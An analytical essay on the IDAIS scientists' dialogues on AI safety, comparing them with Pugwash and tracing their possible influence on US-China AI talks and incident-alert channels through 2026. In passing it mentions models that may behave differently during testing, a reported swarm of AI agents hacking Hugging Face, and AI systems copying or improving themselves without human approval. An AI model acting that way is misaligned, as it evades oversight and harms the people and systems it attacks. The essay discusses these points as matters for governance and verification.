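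More people from AI companies have signed since the first meeting. The Beijing signers included Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from a leading American developer. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. According to IDAIS, the Shanghai signers also included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and two people from a research institute under China's industry ministry. No head of a leading American developer signed any of the first four statements. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four original conveners among the London signers.

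The English and Chinese versions do not always match. In English, the 2023 signers believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but in Chinese they believe that it will pose one. The difference is probably due to loose translation, but it put the Chinese signers on record at home with the stronger claim.

A difference between the English and Chinese versions of the London statement could matter more, because it affects who counts as the "non-state actors" whom the signers want governments to stop. The English footnote defines them as "individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities" that mean to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private firm that hacks under contract to a ministry seems to fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. Scientists can leave this difference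 unresolved, but officials negotiating an agreement on cyberattacks would have to settle it.

### Traces in policy

Officials heard some of these recommendations. On the second day in Beijing in 2024, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is an organiser's impression, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit them to anything. The Shanghai participants also presented their statement to officials and executives.

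Some signers also hold positions from which they could influence policy. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who between them signed the first three IDAIS statements, among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. MIRI is an American research group that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs. The overlap does not show that the dialogues influenced the association. Beijing and the foreign organisers may each have chosen these men because they are China's best-known experts on the subject.

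Zheng Nanning, an engineer who signed none of the first four statements, gave the best-documented briefing on AI to China's top leaders when he addressed the Politburo in April 2025. That July, he warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, according to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy whose head signed the Shanghai statement, publishes the newsletter.

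At the same conference, China released an action plan on global AI governance with detailed safety proposals. It came out within days of the IDAIS statement, so officials must have written most of it beforehand. Earlier statements could have influenced them, but nobody has published a draft or memo that shows it. A year later, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) covered human control and critical infrastructure, both of which the London signers had raised in April. The similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because many governments were already worried about both.

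There are similar coincidences in Western policy. The first IDAIS statement appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. China and the United States both endorsed the summit's declaration, but diplomats would have negotiated nearly all of it before the statement appeared. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to deploy models that exceeded it. One of them was Zhipu, whose chief executive had just signed the red lines. But Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023, before any IDAIS meeting, so the idea had other sources.

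Zhang's claim that governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference would carry more weight if he had named a policy document.

### Official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The talks produced no joint statement, and there was no second round. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

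Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments did not formalise it at the time, though some later accounts treat the discussion as an agreement to resume talks.

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) noted in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) adds in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

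After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with its next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

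Bessent said in New York on 11 November that he hoped the two countries would also exchange standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix TV's *US to Consult China on "Super Intelligence" at Shenzhen APEC Meeting* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

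Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of this commitment. Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" AI makes, then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part when a drone chooses a target, while the second would allow a general to order an attack and leave the drones to choose their targets.

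The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to a news aggregator's brief report, which does not explain what the guardrails are (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The dispute over AI chips continues (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

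### Promises that needed a government

Only governments could agree on human involvement in military decisions, because only they command armed forces. Only they could also promise to warn each other officially of an incident. Scientists at IDAIS had recommended incident reporting in Venice two years before Bessent proposed his mechanism, but they could not make either government report incidents.

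The channel will nevertheless depend on companies. Suppose an American developer discovers that its AI agents have broken into computers in China. This is plausible, since Lim and Kok report that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The developer's engineers would know first. They or their managers would have to tell Washington, and officials would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to Beijing. Someone there would then have to answer the call and believe the explanation.

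Chinese officials have not always answered their US counterparts. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach them in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

Scientists could help with parts of this procedure, such as proposing how to classify incidents or working out what technical evidence a government could share without revealing how a model works. A company could promise to notify its own government quickly. But neither scientists nor companies could promise that a president would tell a rival leader about an embarrassing failure.

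### The Soviet comparison

The way IDAIS chooses its Chinese participants has a disadvantage that the Soviet method did not. The Soviet party leadership had approved Topchiev's trips and expected his reports. A Chinese professor invited to London by a foreign non-profit may return with an interesting idea but have nobody in government expecting to hear it, unless he already holds an advisory post.

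No Chinese directives are public, but the texts the Chinese participants signed give indirect evidence about their freedom. In Beijing they endorsed making access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules, even though Lim and Kok note that their government objects to measures that might stop it from catching up in AI. In London they agreed that delaying release is "particularly important" for models whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them. Chinese companies are among the main suppliers of these models. The scientists were therefore willing to sign recommendations that could hurt Chinese firms.

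The three Soviet scientists who signed the 1962 statement on sealed seismic stations also departed slightly from their government's policy, probably with permission. The Chinese signers may have had permission too, or officials may have thought a scientists' statement was not important enough to stop.

Chinese participants have been able to publicise their views at home, which the Soviet editors of the planned arms control journal could not do in 1962. Tsinghua posted the whole London statement on its website in both languages. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) describes an interview with a Chinese business news service in which Yao argued for stronger safety governance and complained that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, has no theoretical guarantees. The authorities allow this discussion because it does not challenge the party, but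 it gives Chinese engineers and officials access to the arguments.

Access to leaders is harder to compare because the private advice Chinese scientists give is mostly secret. Topchiev could write to Khrushchev, and Velikhov became close to Gorbachev. Nobody has shown that an IDAIS participant has similar access to Xi. Foreigners sometimes meet powerful officials directly. Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, received Geoffrey Hinton and other experts on 24 July 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Szilard had needed Topchiev as an intermediary, but Hinton did not need one. However, the official account focuses on Shanghai's development and cooperation through its AI conference, so it is not evidence that Hinton changed anyone's mind about risk.

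Scientists can check some claims about AI without anyone's permission. An American scientist can download a Chinese open-weight model and test whether it helps with a cyberattack. A Chinese scientist usually cannot test the leading American models this way, because their developers keep the weights private. On this point the American companies are the more secretive side, as the Soviets were at Pugwash.

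Neither side can inspect the other's unreleased models or military systems in this way. A government could break a promise to keep a human involved in military decisions without leaving anything for a foreign scientist to measure, so the promise would be as hard to check from abroad as the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk was. Even a model that outsiders can test may be hard to judge, because it may behave differently during the test. The Shanghai meeting was about this problem.

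The Venice signers wanted research on ways to narrow this gap. Auditors could examine a developer's records, software could record what happened during training, and mechanisms built into AI chips could help confirm the developer's declarations. Chinese and Western scientists could develop such methods and try to defeat them together, much as Soviet and American seismologists worked together with their instruments in Kazakhstan. Governments would still have to let them use the methods where verification mattered.

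The biggest difference from Pugwash is that some participants in AI dialogues can carry out part of what they agree to. Governments controlled nuclear weapons, so neither a Soviet academician nor an American professor could delay a warhead. Companies build most advanced AI, and their executives can decide to test a model for another month or keep it private. The head of Zhipu therefore has more power to carry out part of a statement he signs than anyone at Pugwash had, but he also has competitors and a government that wants Chinese AI to succeed.

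Western participants with employers raise a similar problem. Lim and Kok quote a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the prospect of China overtaking America in AI a "grave danger". An Anthropic researcher can hold that view and still sign a call for cooperation, but Chinese colleagues may wonder how much they can infer from the signature about the company's intentions. Soviet officials may have had the same doubt about Wiesner in 1962.

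Scientists at Pugwash also had fewer other ways to meet than AI researchers do now. Chinese and Western AI researchers write papers together, read each other's work online and meet at technical conferences. Ideas can therefore spread more easily, but it is harder to prove that a particular dialogue spread them. The official channel gives scientists an obvious place to send proposals, but it also means governments no longer need private meetings just to exchange messages about AI.

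### A signature under the red lines

Suppose a professor at a Chinese university, a professor at an American one, and a scientist at an American AI company all sign the Beijing statement. One of its red lines is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance".

Signing creates no legal obligations. Most of the text concerns what AI systems, developers and regulators should do. The only thing the signers say they will do themselves is build on the list of red lines at future dialogues. Any other commitment is a moral one that follows from publicly endorsing the red lines.

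The Chinese professor can refuse to let his students build a program that spreads copies of itself without approval. He can test other people's models for this ability and publish the results, unless his university or the authorities object. If he sits on a government committee, he can recommend a rule. He cannot promise that China will adopt it, and if Beijing decides against it, he will probably have to keep his objections private.

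The American professor has about the same control over her laboratory. She can also write newspaper articles attacking the government for ignoring the red line and campaign for a law to enforce it, but no official has to listen to her. If she advises a government or an AI company, she may have confidentiality duties that her Chinese colleague does not know about.

The company scientist works closest to the AI systems but does not control them. He can object when a manager proposes to let a model improve its successor with little supervision, and he can refuse to work on the project or resign. His signature does not commit the company unless the company authorised it, and the company could dismiss him and continue the project.

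He might also argue that the project does not cross the line. If a manager approves a month-long run in which a model designs and trains a better one, a human has explicitly approved it. It is less clear whether the human has given enough "assistance". The other two signers may have thought they were ruling out this kind of run. A usable commitment would have to specify who approves which steps, how often, and who outside the company can check.

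If the company's chief executive signed the statement instead, she could order engineers to stop such runs until a person had reviewed each new version, and she could let auditors see the records. But she would have to promise this separately, because the statement does not include it. Her board might replace her, and her competitors would still be free to continue such runs.

### Whether the meetings are worth holding

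Sceptics have a good case that signing these statements asks little of the signers, who mostly agree about the danger before they arrive, and that companies can ignore the statements. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, made a related criticism of the official notification mechanism, telling Lim and Kok that it lacked private-sector involvement and would do little to reduce competition between the two countries. His criticism applies more strongly to scientists' recommendations, which no government has adopted as an obligation.

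The Senate staff worried that only the Western scientists at Pugwash could publicly pressure their government, and the same worry applies to the dialogues with China. But the IDAIS signers have called on both countries to show restraint, and Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown. If Beijing hoped the dialogues would hold back American development, it has had little success.

Distrust could make the talks irrelevant, but a dispute in September 2026 did not prevent cooperation on a narrower problem. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Beijing called the charge groundless. Less than two weeks later, Bessent and He were in New York discussing incident warnings.

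Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying founded, argued to Lim and Kok that the mechanism does not require strategic trust, because both countries only have to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. His centre takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, so he has a professional interest in such cooperation, but his argument is sound. Two governments can warn each other about a runaway cyberattack while still competing over chips.

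Supporters of IDAIS can claim, on the same basis, that its meetings help scientists find out which dangers both sides recognise, prepare proposals before officials need them, and learn whom to contact. These benefits are plausible even if no IDAIS statement has changed a policy. Organisers should not, however, count a meeting with officials as a policy change.

### Evidence of a change in policy

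The best evidence that a dialogue influenced policy would be a dated memo in which a participant recommends a specific measure from the dialogue to an official, followed by a government decision to adopt it for the same stated reason. The evidence would be stronger if the government had previously opposed the measure. A general promise to keep AI under human control would be weak evidence, because officials could have made it without the dialogue.

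Even a specific proposal can have several sources. If a government required developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, the idea could have come from the first two IDAIS statements, from the October 2023 paper in which Yao, Zhang and Xue joined Western scientists in making the same demand, or from somewhere else. Only records of the decision could show where officials had learned of it.

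To connect the incident channel to the Venice statement, researchers would need the American and Chinese drafts from before September 2026. A passage taken from the statement, or a briefing by one of its signers, would establish the connection. Bessent's public explanation of the need for more transparency between the two leading AI powers is not enough to show this. Interviews with officials could help, particularly if the officials described which of the dialogues' proposals they rejected as well as any they used.

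Changes inside companies could be easier to trace. A developer might publish a new rule for delaying a model's release, name the London statement as a reason, and then delay a model under that rule. Its internal messages would show whether the statement had persuaded managers or only given them something respectable to cite for a decision they had already made.
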